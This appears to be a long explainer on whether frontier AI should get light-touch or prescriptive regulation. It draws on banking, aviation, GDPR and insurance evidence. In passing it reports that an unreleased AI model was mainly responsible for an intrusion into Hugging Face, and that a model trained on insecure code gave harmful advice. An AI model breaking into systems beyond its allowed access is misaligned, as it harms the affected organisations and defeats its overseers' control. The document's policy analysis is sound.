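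The relays of 2003 are a warning about leaving each company to set such limits alone. If 1,000 retailers' agents all stop ordering at once, each retailer protects its own money, but their suppliers may lose most of a day's business. Breakers that protect a whole system need some coordination over when they act and in what order.

A grounding order stops everyone from using a faulty product until someone fixes it. Aviation regulators can issue one overnight because airlines know which software each aircraft has and an aircraft on the ground is safe. With AI, many organisations do not know which model their products use, and a hospital is not necessarily safer when its software stops. The American order that led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026 worked somewhat like a grounding order, but older models happened to be available as a fallback. An order covering every version would need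 a plan for users who could not do without a model until the fault was fixed.

Recalls depend on knowing who has the product. When Merck withdrew Vioxx, pharmacies could take one named drug off their shelves. A provider that recalls a faulty AI model may know which vendors use it but not which hospitals bought those vendors' products.

An AI provider can limit harm by staging its releases, restoring an old version or suspending an account, and a customer can require human approval for risky actions. In the banking and aviation cases, an outside authority could also act when a company did not. For AI, stopping a fault still depends mostly on the provider noticing it and choosing to act.

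## What is the case for light-touch regulation?

Supporters of light-touch regulation expect detailed rules to miss the real dangers, delay useful products and drive development abroad, even if AI services lack safeguards that banks and airlines have and the law could require them. Some also think such rules would leave even fewer suppliers, and so increase the dependence they were meant to make safer.

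### Who makes the case

The libertarian writer Adam Thierer calls for "permissionless innovation" in AI. Under this approach, the government would enforce existing laws and help industry set voluntary standards (Winter and Bullock, *Radical Optionality*, 2026).

President Trump made a similar case to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but reports of the speech differ on a crucial word. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", which would include strong domestic rules. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust", which would limit his objection to international rules. Both report him saying that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management. Days earlier, the Commerce Department had issued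 a rule requiring data-centre operators in five countries to obtain American licences before supplying customers with advanced chips. In June it had demanded licences for foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. The administration therefore opposes strict rules in general but has imposed some on national security grounds.

Other critics of strict rules want much more law than Thierer does. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023), who co-founded the machine learning teaching and research group fast.ai, opposes licences for developing models but supports rules for high-risk uses and duties to disclose information. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose limits on who may build powerful models but favour transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower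 protection. They call the choice between regulation and innovation "a false tradeoff".

### Rules written too early

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that rules set in advance work badly for AI, because it is hard to identify the risks before people use the technology. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe often differ by orders of magnitude, and there is no record of similar events to check them against. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would prevent a $100 billion disaster. It saves an average of $10 billion a year if the annual chance of disaster is 1 in 10, but only $10 million, far less than it costs, if the chance is 1 in 10,000. A regulator that cannot tell which figure is closer has no sound basis for requiring the safeguard.

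This objection is much weaker when applied to dependence on a few suppliers than to catastrophe, because providers publish how often their services fail and a hospital can find out what stops working when its AI model fails. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, similarly points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on the harms that AI already causes.

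Winter and Bullock accept that governments are poor at predicting technology, but argue that governments can become better informed. Recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers take years, so a government that waits for a crisis may regulate harshly and badly. They want governments to avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate.

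A decision to wait also depends on a forecast of AI progress. Howard wrote in 2023 that "we have time", citing an estimate that transformative artificial general intelligence had less than a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. Progress since then has made such a low figure hard to defend.

A rule that suits today's technology can soon be out of date. In 1992 the United States passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. Winter and Bullock think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet has held up better. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about legal categories. A law that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk" covers both a system that decides claims and one that only turns scanned letters into text.

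How quickly a rule becomes outdated depends on what it specifies. A limit on copying cassettes is useless once people stop using them, but a requirement to restore service within four hours would still apply to next year's model. Clear rules can also help a technology spread. Narayanan and Kapoor note that registrations of small drones in the United States rose rapidly after the aviation regulator set rules for them in 2016, because companies knew what they were allowed to do.

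### A $10 million bill

Complying with a rule often costs a small company about as much as a large one, since a safety plan takes roughly as many lawyers and engineers to write for a thousand customers as for a million. If compliance costs $10 million a year and each company's profit before that cost is 10 per cent of its revenue, compliance would take all the profit of a company with $100 million in revenue but only 1 per cent of the profit of a company with $10 billion.

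| Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue | Profit before the rule | Profit after the rule | Profit if companies under $200 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | $5 million | $5 million loss | $5 million |
| $500 million | 2% | $50 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | $1 billion | $990 million | $990 million |

The rule barely affects the largest company but could put the smallest out of business. The smallest company's customers would then probably move to a larger supplier, so a rule meant to make AI safer would leave more customers exposed to the same supplier's failures.

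Exempting companies with revenue below $200 million solves the smallest company's problem but gives others a reason not to grow. A company with a 10% profit margin makes $19.9 million on revenue of $199 million. If its revenue grows to $201 million, it has to pay the $10 million compliance cost, and its profit falls to $10.1 million. Its revenue has to reach $299 million before it earns as much as it did just below the threshold. Lawmakers can soften this by phasing in duties as a company grows, starting with cheap ones such as reporting incidents.

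An exemption also leaves some risk uncovered, because a supplier with only $50 million in revenue could provide the model used in most hospitals' pharmacy software.

A cost of this size probably makes little difference to concentration in frontier models, because the industry spends roughly 10,000 times as much each year on model development, by Menlo Ventures' estimate. A long wait for approval would matter more. If a developer has borrowed $1 billion at 10 per cent interest to train a model, a six-month wait costs it $50 million in interest, and rivals' models improve in the meantime. The $10 million bill is a greater threat to the smaller companies that build products on frontier models.

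### What happened after the GDPR

The best evidence on how regulation affects concentration in a related industry comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied its effect on the outside vendors that websites use for services such as advertising and counting visitors. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted.

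In the week after the law took effect, websites' use of these vendors fell by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and the concentration index for vendors rose by 17 per cent, from 146 to 171. Even the higher figure is very low, because there are many vendors and a website can use several at once. Google and Facebook accounted for the rise, and without them the index would have fallen.

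The effect was mostly temporary. The study's 2023 version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, reports that vendor use and overall concentration had returned to about their earlier levels by the end of 2018. Concentration stayed higher among advertising vendors, which regulators had scrutinised most. European regulators fined no websites over their vendors in 2018, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites resumed using more vendors partly because they came to expect less enforcement. The recovery is therefore weak evidence that a strictly enforced law would have had only a brief effect. The later months are also harder to interpret because other industry changes had more time to affect the results.

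*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration increased.

Vendors' own compliance costs do not fully explain these results. The websites chose which vendors to keep and faced penalties themselves if they shared personal data unlawfully, so a large vendor may have seemed safer. Exempting small vendors from the paperwork would not have removed that reason to avoid them, and might have made them look riskier. The same could happen with AI if a law makes hospitals answerable for the models they use. A hospital's lawyers would probably prefer a well-known provider to an exempt start-up, unless the law also gave smaller suppliers an affordable way to prove their products were safe.

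The study also shows that concentration can rise while common exposure falls. The share of the websites using Google Analytics, the leading service for measuring audiences, fell from 78 per cent before the law to 72 per cent a week later. Google's share of the remaining business rose, but a failure of Google Analytics would have affected fewer websites.

### Licences and single points of failure

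Howard argues that the main danger of licensing is that it would concentrate power. A general-purpose model can do almost anything, so nobody can guarantee that it will never cause harm. A regulator that required that guarantee would have to keep the model itself from the public and allow access only through a restricted service, such as a chatbot. A few companies would then have full use of the most powerful technology, while everyone else had a limited version. Open-weight models could not meet the standard, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it, and an exemption based on revenue would not help them.

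Narayanan and Kapoor add that limiting who may build powerful models creates single points of failure, and compare this to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They would put resilience first, meaning steps taken in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Examples include early-warning systems, better defences for likely targets and more competition, including from open-weight models.

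This is a strong argument against restrictive licences, but many prescriptive rules do not limit who may build a model. For example, a rule requiring providers to give 90 days' notice before withdrawing a model would not give them any power over their rivals. Light regulation has not produced many suppliers. American law required no licence to develop a model, yet the top three providers took a growing share of API spending.

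Resilience also costs money that governments have been slow to spend. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government's record has been "underwhelming", because resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies. Companies have little reason to fill the gap, since each weighs only its own losses. A law requiring hospitals to keep a tested fallback would be prescriptive and would also increase resilience.

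Howard would regulate the use of models instead of their development, arguing that a model cannot do harm until someone uses it. The intrusion into Hugging Face makes the two harder to separate, because the model mainly responsible was an unreleased one that OpenAI was testing. Howard could reply that running a model with access to other computers counts as use, but then regulating use would mean regulating what developers do in their own laboratories.

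### What delay costs

When a regulator delays a useful product, people go without its benefits, which can include protection. Kapoor and Narayanan describe programs, freely available for years, that find software flaws far faster than people can. Attackers could use them, but so could software companies, which knew their own systems better. The American government tried to restrict encryption because it might help criminals, but courts and later administrations reversed most of those limits. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

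Some people share this concern even though they expect AI to be far more disruptive than Narayanan and Kapoor do. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects their main thesis but agrees that the West should not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their means of attack.

The best reply is that a delay sometimes helps defenders. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software that take hospitals 30 days to fix. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers have up to 30 days to exploit the flaws. If hospitals and their suppliers get it 30 days early, they can finish the repairs before attackers get the model. If the regulator keeps the model from everyone for 30 days, the hospitals gain nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that well-run evaluations before release could give defenders such a head start. They doubt that longer restrictions would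 work, because open-weight models reach similar abilities within months.

Critics of regulation often cite nuclear power as an example of the harm caution can do. Winter and Bullock write that regulation arguably prevented cheap, clean electricity, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that more nuclear plants would have avoided. They give no construction costs to support this, and how much regulators are to blame is disputed. American reactors became much more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s partly because of safety rules, but also because interest rates were high, companies built few plants to the same design, and some managed construction badly.

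These causes are hard to separate because each makes the others worse. Suppose a company borrows $5 billion to build a reactor, in equal instalments at the start of each year. If construction takes ten years instead of five, the extra interest is about $2 billion at 10 per cent but only $0.6 billion at 4 per cent. If a regulator's demand for changes caused the delay, one economist might attribute the whole $2 billion to regulation and another most of it to interest rates. Lighter rules might also have led to more accidents, which could have killed people and turned the public further against nuclear power.

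The nuclear power example supports a warning about slow approval and rules that change halfway through a project. It is much less relevant to duties that apply while a service is running, such as telling customers about a fault. Winter and Bullock point out that hardly anyone would extend the case for lighter rules on nuclear power to private ownership of nuclear weapons.

### Can lawsuits and insurance do the job?

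Much of the case for light-touch regulation depends on general law. Howard argues that most regulation works through liability, under which people are responsible for the harm they do, but the maker of a general tool is responsible only if it was negligent or clearly contributed. Courts can judge harm after it happens, so nobody has to predict it. Insurance could add private supervision, because an insurer that pays for accidents has reason to charge careless companies more and to refuse those that don't take basic precautions.

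Narayanan and Kapoor think liability suits AI better than rules set in advance, but they see important limits. It can be hard to prove what caused a loss, and fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products. Proving the cause is especially hard for a hospital that does not know which model its software uses.

Liability also deters less when a shared failure would cost more than the provider can pay. Suppose a provider is worth $20 billion, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a failure that costs its customers $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the provider can lose only what it is worth, so its expected loss is $200 million. The provider would therefore lose money by spending $500 million a year to prevent the failure, even though society would gain.

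Compulsory insurance might close this gap, if insurers were willing to sell it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken a visible public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. They advertised cover in 53 per cent of those 461 and excluded the threat in 20 per cent. In the other 27 per cent, the policy neither clearly covered nor excluded it. Several insurers now cover false statements by a model, for example, or a gradual decline in its accuracy.

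None of the products covers the combined losses of many insured companies when one upstream provider fails. A single company might be able to claim under its own policy, though the wording is often unclear. Leung and colleagues find that the combined risk does not meet three conditions for private insurance: losses should be largely independent, they should have an upper limit, and premiums should be affordable.

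Some arithmetic shows how the first failure leads to the third. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million. The average total loss is $10 million a year whether or not the losses are linked. If they are independent, the total will almost never exceed $20 million, and a premium somewhat above $10,000 per company is enough. If all the losses come from one model's failure, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It has to keep about $1 billion available at all times. If investors expect an 8 per cent return for putting that money at risk, this adds $80 million a year:

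($10 million + $80 million) / 1,000 = $90,000 per company

Few companies would pay $90,000 a year to cover an average loss of $10,000.

Leung and colleagues examined insurers' public statements, not their contracts, so the real extent of cover is uncertain and probably smaller than those statements suggest. The market is also young and may develop. Leung and colleagues discuss six ways to handle the shared risk. Two already exist to some extent. Providers promise to compensate customers for certain claims, and customers can divide their work among several suppliers. Next, groups of similar companies might insure one another. Reinsurance pools and bonds that pay out after a major failure would need better data on incidents, and bonds would also need an agreed measure of when a failure has occurred. The last option is a government guarantee like the one the United States provides for terrorism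 insurance.

Liability and insurance may therefore work well for harm to one customer at a time, but they are weakest for failures that hit many customers at once, which are what make dependence on a few providers dangerous. Better disclosure of outages and their causes would help insurers price these failures, but getting it might require a legal duty to disclose. If a country relied entirely on private insurance, taxpayers could also end up covering the largest losses.

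### Would development move elsewhere?

Strict rules in one country may send investment and researchers to another. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that venture capital investment in EU technology companies fell when the GDPR arrived, though other causes may have contributed. Writing about catastrophic risk, Winter and Bullock argue that if democracies restrict AI research, authoritarian states will almost certainly continue theirs. Trump has repeatedly warned that international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, called at a summit for AI to remain under human control.

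How easily a company can avoid a rule depends on what triggers the rule. A developer can avoid a rule on training models by training them abroad and selling the service back into the country, but it can avoid a rule on selling to European customers only by giving up those customers. If a provider earned $2 billion of its $10 billion revenue in Europe, leaving would save it a $10 million compliance cost but lose it the $2 billion in sales. Even if it stayed, it might release new models there later than elsewhere.

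The GDPR applies to foreign companies that serve people in the EU. Batikas and colleagues found that even websites aimed at audiences outside the EU and not bound by the law reduced their connections to technology vendors. Large markets can therefore set conditions for services that companies build elsewhere. A small country has less bargaining power, and no country can use its market to control a developer that does not want to sell there. The threat of relocation is therefore a better argument against strict limits on research than against duties to a service's customers.

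### Who writes the rules?

Large companies have the experts, data and money to influence the rules they will have to follow. Howard fears that a licensing board would come to serve the companies it was supposed to control, while deciding who else could enter the market. Anderljung and colleagues proposed standards and possibly licences in the 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Howard notes that many of them had links to OpenAI or Google.

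Europe's experience gives this concern some support. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes a study by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that providers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Oleart and Flores Moleón argue that large technology companies have become "co-stewards" of the system because they help turn its general duties into working methods. Officials also depend on the companies' expertise and computing power. However, independent experts drafted the code after consulting nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals, and the EU's AI Office chairs the group of signatories that discusses how to apply it. The study offers an interpretation of how influence works but does not measure how much the companies weakened the rules.

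Companies can also exert this kind of influence under light-touch regulation, because it relies on standards they can write with even less supervision. Howard quotes Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, who imagines the head of JPMorgan telling Congress that finance is too complicated for lawmakers and that banks should set their own limits. Schaake concludes that "businesses cannot set disinterested regulations", an objection that applies to voluntary standards at least as much as to official ones.

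A regulator is harder to mislead if its own staff can test a model and question the developer's account of it. Howard opposes licences but wants governments to build this expertise, because officials who do not understand AI have little choice but to defer to the industry.

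## What is the case for prescriptive regulation?

Supporters of prescriptive regulation argue that a provider left to itself will spend too little on preventing failures, because other people bear most of the harm, and that lawsuits afterwards cannot make up for this. They accept that rules cost money and can go out of date. Experience in banking and aviation gives some support to their argument, but detailed rules have also failed in both industries.

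### The 2023 proposal

*Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, is the early statement of this case for frontier AI. It points out that a model can have dangerous abilities nobody predicted, that users find ways round its safeguards, and that other people can steal or reproduce it. The paper calls for governments to develop safety standards with outside experts, make developers report what they are building, and give an authority the power to punish violations. The standards would require developers to test for dangerous abilities, let outsiders examine the model, decide on each release based on the risks found, and reassess those risks afterwards. Licences would apply only to the most dangerous work, and the paper suggests they might be excessive for the models of 2023.

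When the paper came out, a commentator at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, agreed that some form of licensing would probably be necessary. The commentator also wanted a liability system and competition rules to stop licensed companies from abusing their power.

Anderljung and colleagues discuss weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, not outages, but much of their reasoning also applies to dependence on a few suppliers. They want developers to be able to withdraw a model at short notice. They add that nobody should use a model where its sudden withdrawal would be dangerous, unless robust precautions are in place. This would apply to a hospital that cannot work without its model.

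### The safeguard nobody buys

The basic argument is that a provider does not bear most of the cost of its own failure. Anderljung and colleagues give this as the reason AI needs guardrails at all. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and removes a 1 per cent yearly chance of a failure that would cost society $20 billion, of which the provider would bear $1 billion. The safeguard would save society an expected $200 million a year, but it would save the provider only $10 million, so the provider would lose money by adopting it.

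| | Society as a whole | The provider |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the failure happens | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| Average loss avoided each year | $200 million | $10 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $50 million | $50 million |
| Net result | $150 million gain | $40 million loss |

The provider declines to pay for the safeguard, even if its managers are careful and know all these figures. The safeguard would be worth buying for the provider only if its own share of the loss were at least $5 billion.

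The best reply is that customers can pay for the safeguard. If they bear the other $19 billion of harm, it saves them an average of $190 million a year. The provider could install it, raise its prices by $60 million in total, and leave everyone better off. But customers will pay only if they can tell that the safeguard exists, and only for losses that fall on them. If $16 billion of the harm falls on patients, passengers and other people who have no contract with the provider, the safeguard is worth $30 million a year to customers. Adding the provider's $10 million brings the total to $40 million, which is still less than the safeguard costs.

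A regulator can also get the figures wrong. The safeguard is worth its cost to society if the yearly chance of failure is above 0.25 per cent. If the true chance is 0.1 per cent, a rule requiring the safeguard wastes $30 million a year.

### Competition between careful and careless firms

A company that spends more on safety than its rivals may lose business to them. Banking regulators responded to this danger in 1988 by agreeing the first Basel Accord, an international minimum for bank capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses). In *Constraining discretion in bank regulation* (2013), Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, explains that regulators designed the accord to prevent a "race to the bottom" among countries.

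The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose two providers each make $500 million a year, and an extra month of safety testing costs $50 million. If only one of them tests, it loses $100 million of profit to the other as customers switch to the other's newer model. Each provider that skips the tests also costs itself and its rival an average of $40 million each per year, because its accidents put customers off AI in general.

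| This provider's profit if it | Rival tests | Rival does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | $450 million | $310 million |
| Does not test | $560 million | $420 million |

Each provider does better by skipping the tests whatever its rival does, so each ends up with $420 million. A rule requiring both to test would leave each with $450 million. This is the strongest form of the argument that common rules let careful firms compete. The Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* adds that clear rules help growth because developers can predict what the law will require.

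The result depends on how customers behave. If they preferred a tested model enough to shift just $20 million of profit to the provider offering it, both providers would test without any rule. That could happen more easily with tests for reliability, which customers notice, than with tests for a rare danger to outsiders.

Common rules also make companies more alike. If every provider has to use the same safety test, they may all miss a fault that a different test might have caught. A rule can reduce this problem by setting a minimum and leaving companies free to do more.

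### When correction comes too late

General law mostly acts after harm has occurred, which does not help if the harm is irreversible. Anderljung and colleagues would regulate only models that could do damage too serious to remedy adequately afterwards. They cite the case of LLaMA, a language model that Meta shared with approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted its parameters on several websites. Meta could not have recalled those copies even if the model had turned out to be dangerous.

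Since someone could also steal a model before its release, Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers might need a licence to build the most dangerous models as well as to release them. They compare this to American rules that require a special certificate for experimental aircraft and registration for most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins. The 2026 incidents strengthen this argument, because an unreleased model was mainly responsible for the intrusion into Hugging Face.

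One objection is that nobody can find every danger in advance. Anderljung and colleagues concede this, and describe how, years after GPT-3's release, a user found a string of letters that made it malfunction. They also quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that some of a model's abilities are discovered only after a million people have used it. A long ban on release would delay these discoveries as well as the harm. Releasing a model in stages is a better way to learn what it can do, and a law could require it.

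The case for prescriptive regulation is strongest for harm that a provider cannot undo, such as the theft of a model or a cyberattack. It is weaker for a bad update to a hosted model, because the provider can reverse the update within minutes, although that would not undo any wrong payments or doses it had already caused.

### Losses that no company could pay

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, Wills argues that liability may not deal well with risks to society as a whole, partly because companies can pay only a limited amount. If courts made the provider in the safeguard example pay for the entire $20 billion loss, it would buy the safeguard, unless the company was worth less than $5 billion and would go bankrupt before paying the full amount.

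The leading providers are worth far more than that. At its late-2025 valuation, OpenAI could on paper pay for a $20 billion failure many times over, so for companies of that size the argument applies only to much larger disasters. But a valuation is not cash, and a developer would struggle to raise money from investors just after its main product had caused a disaster.

Lawmakers could also require providers to hold enough of their own money to pay for a large failure, and let them decide how to prevent one. Banks' capital requirements work partly this way.

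### Duties too vague to enforce

If a law only tells a provider to take reasonable care, an inspector has little to check and the provider can argue that almost any precaution was enough. Even officials can easily misread a vague instruction. In 2006, a panel at Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) named several issues at the bank Northern Rock that needed "close and continuous supervision". The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) reports that the FSA's auditors later found its supervisors had not properly understood the phrase. An instruction to reassess the bank's funding every month and record the result would have been much harder to misunderstand.

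Precise duties have a different weakness. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the more predictable a regulator's demands are, the easier it is for a company to satisfy them while ignoring their purpose. Suppose the law requires every model to pass a published list of 500 safety questions. A developer could train its model on those questions and get a perfect score without making the model any safer. The essay proposes letting officials ask for any information they consider relevant.

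### Supervising the developers

Wills proposes supervision, in which officials can see a company's private information and have wide discretion over what to do about it. A law would forbid developers to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors would read regular reports, request documents and observe internal meetings. They would also learn about models that developers use internally. At first they might just pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, order changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

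Supervision is only partly prescriptive, because the authority has strong powers but the law does not specify most duties. Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, recommends it only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could work. Wills thinks frontier AI meets these conditions.

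The small number of frontier developers creates much common exposure, but it also makes supervision feasible. The LessWrong essay reports that in 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight most important American bank groups. The essay counts between three and six American companies at the frontier of AI. At the same staffing level, six companies would need at most 120 supervisors.

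The main objection is that supervisors may come to favour the companies they oversee. They spend their days with the companies' staff, could earn far more by working for the companies, and do much of their work in secret. Wills also warns that discretion can make decisions arbitrary and leave companies unsure how to comply, and that supervisors' files would attract hackers. Banking and nuclear regulators have some defences against favouritism, such as moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years and making them wait several years before working for one they supervised.

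Supervisors can also examine the same issue at several companies at once. Bank regulators did more of this after 2008, because examining banks one at a time had led them to neglect risks that arose between banks. The LessWrong essay considers similar risks among AI agents too speculative to plan for yet. But some providers already share networks and contractors, so examining several companies' suppliers together would be useful now.

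### Registration before standards

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that governments still know too little about frontier models to say when and how to regulate them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, would start with a register of the most advanced models, an idea first proposed with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in July 2023. Developers would tell the government in confidence how large these models are, what data they used, which tests they ran and what risks they know of, but would not have to meet any safety standard.

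Businesses that buy access to a model would have to check that it is registered, as employers check that a new employee may legally work in the country. This would spread the work of enforcement across thousands of customers and make it difficult for foreign developers to avoid the law. The government could also stop businesses from using a model by suspending its registration.

That switch would cause an immediate outage for customers who depend on the model, so a register would need the same kind of fallback plan as a grounding order.

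### Northern Rock and the FSA

The UK's Financial Services Authority's record before 2008 is a well-known example of lighter oversight failing. In September 2007 Northern Rock suffered the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times, according to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report*. The bank had relied too heavily on borrowing from financial markets, which stopped lending to it that summer.

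Eighteen months earlier, an FSA panel had put Northern Rock under its lightest regime and extended the time between major reviews from two years to three. The CFO reports that until early 2007 the bank's supervisors worked in departments that otherwise dealt mainly with insurers. None of the heads of department met the bank's senior managers between January 2005 and August 2007. The supervisors kept no formal records of key meetings. They also gave the panel no serious financial analysis, because the FSA's procedures did not require any.

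*The Turner Review* (2009), by the FSA's new chairman, Adair Turner, traces the wider problem to a belief that markets generally correct themselves and that a bank's managers can judge its strategy better than officials can. FSA staff therefore mainly checked whether banks had proper systems and procedures, and seldom challenged their business models. Management-based regulation of AI could fail in the same way if inspectors check that a provider has a risk plan without asking whether its service is safe. The FSA had also been under political pressure to make supervision "a bit more light touch", its chief executive, Hector Sants, told MPs, according to The Independent.

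But the case is not clear-cut. Turner calls "light touch" a caricature, because the FSA had clear rules and often used its powers. Its supervision of Northern Rock was also unusually poor by its own standards. The FSA's board said in a March 2008 statement, *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, that acceptable supervision might not have changed the outcome. The Treasury Committee blamed the bank's directors most, but also faulted the FSA.

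American supervision was much more intensive and did no better. One agency alone kept more than 30 people on site at a bank of Citibank's size. Turner expected a large British bank to have 10 to 20 supervisors even after the reforms, none of them permanently on site. Canada had relatively few supervisors per bank and came through the crisis fairly well. Turner suggests that Canada's mortgage rules and its limit on banks' borrowing relative to their capital may have helped, which would mean that a few strict rules did more good than a large number of supervisors.

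### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation had detailed safety rules before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but Boeing did much of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed manufacturers' employees to do some of the certification work on new aircraft on its behalf. For the MAX, this included work on MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high.

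Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know. The software could also act on a reading from a single sensor. False readings set it off on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that letting Boeing's employees act for the FAA had created inherent conflicts of interest.

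The best defence of delegation is that flying became much safer over the decades the FAA used it, and that the alternative is expensive. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Officials can also make bad decisions without delegating, as when the FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash while Boeing worked on a repair. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but tightened the FAA's control over it.

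AI regulators would have an even stronger reason than aviation regulators to delegate testing, because developers know far more about their models than officials do. The Boeing 737 MAX case suggests that a regulator can let a company run the tests, but the regulator needs enough expertise to question the results and has to hear about every important change made afterward.

### How banks marked their own exams

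Detailed rules failed in banking too. The first Basel Accord, which was 30 pages long, required banks to hold capital equal to 8 per cent of their assets, adjusted for risk using five weights. An asset with a weight of 50 per cent, for example, counted at half its value. Basel II, agreed in 2004, was 347 pages long and let large banks calculate the weights with their own models.

Haldane describes this as letting banks mark their own exams. At 17 large international banks, the average risk weight fell from over 70 per cent in 1993 to below 40 per cent in 2011. For a bank with $100 billion of assets, that would cut the minimum capital from $5.6 billion to $3.2 billion. If the bank held only the minimum and lost $4 billion, it would survive under the old weights but fail under the new ones. Haldane doubts that banks' assets became so much safer, since the period included the worst crisis in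 decades. When regulators asked banks to assess identical investments, for every $1 of capital required under one bank's model, more than $1,000 was required under another's.

*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) tested whether the complexity of bank capital rules had made them better at identifying weak banks. It covered about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which failed or needed government help in the 2008 financial crisis. Capital measured with risk weights did not differ significantly between the banks that failed and those that survived. The leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets, did differ significantly and was on average 1.2 percentage points lower at the banks that failed.

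Haldane and Madouros recommend regulating banks with a smaller rulebook and strict limits, enforced by fewer but more experienced supervisors who use their judgement. This would not be light-touch regulation. Basel III, the post-crisis agreement, set a minimum leverage ratio of 3 per cent, but they calculate that the largest banks would have needed a ratio above 7 per cent to guard against failure in the crisis.

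The result was different for smaller banks. Among about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, risk-weighted capital predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggest that detailed rules may work better when risks are simple enough to measure. But American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets, and only the weighted measure would reflect that added risk. Haldane acknowledges that no measure of capital predicts failure very well.

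Basel II is good evidence against complicated rules but weaker evidence against specific ones, because its long rulebook let each bank calculate the number that mattered most. An AI law could repeat this mistake by requiring providers to keep the yearly chance of a disaster below 1 in 10,000 but letting them estimate that chance themselves. The limit would look precise, but each provider would effectively decide whether it had complied.

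### When specific rules work

Specific rules work best when regulators know what can go wrong, can measure whether a safeguard works, and expect the technology to stay much the same for several years. Whether frontier AI meets these conditions depends on the duty being imposed.

| Possible duty on a provider | Is the hazard known? | Can a regulator measure compliance? | Will the rule last? |
|---|---|---|---|
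| Restore service within a set time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give notice before withdrawing a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Release updates in stages | Mostly | Yes, but the right waiting time is uncertain | Probably |
| Protect a model from theft | Yes | Partly | Only with regular updates |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Partly | Partly | Only with frequent updates |
| Ensure that a model stays under human control | Partly | Not reliably | Unlikely |

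The first two duties concern running a service, and companies have measured outages and notice periods for decades. The last two concern what a model can do and how it behaves. A rule can require a developer to test for these, but it is much harder to specify what result would prove the model safe. Hadfield cites a model that researchers trained to write insecure computer code. It also began giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects, such as hiring a hitman to deal with an unhappy marriage, which a rule about code would not have covered.

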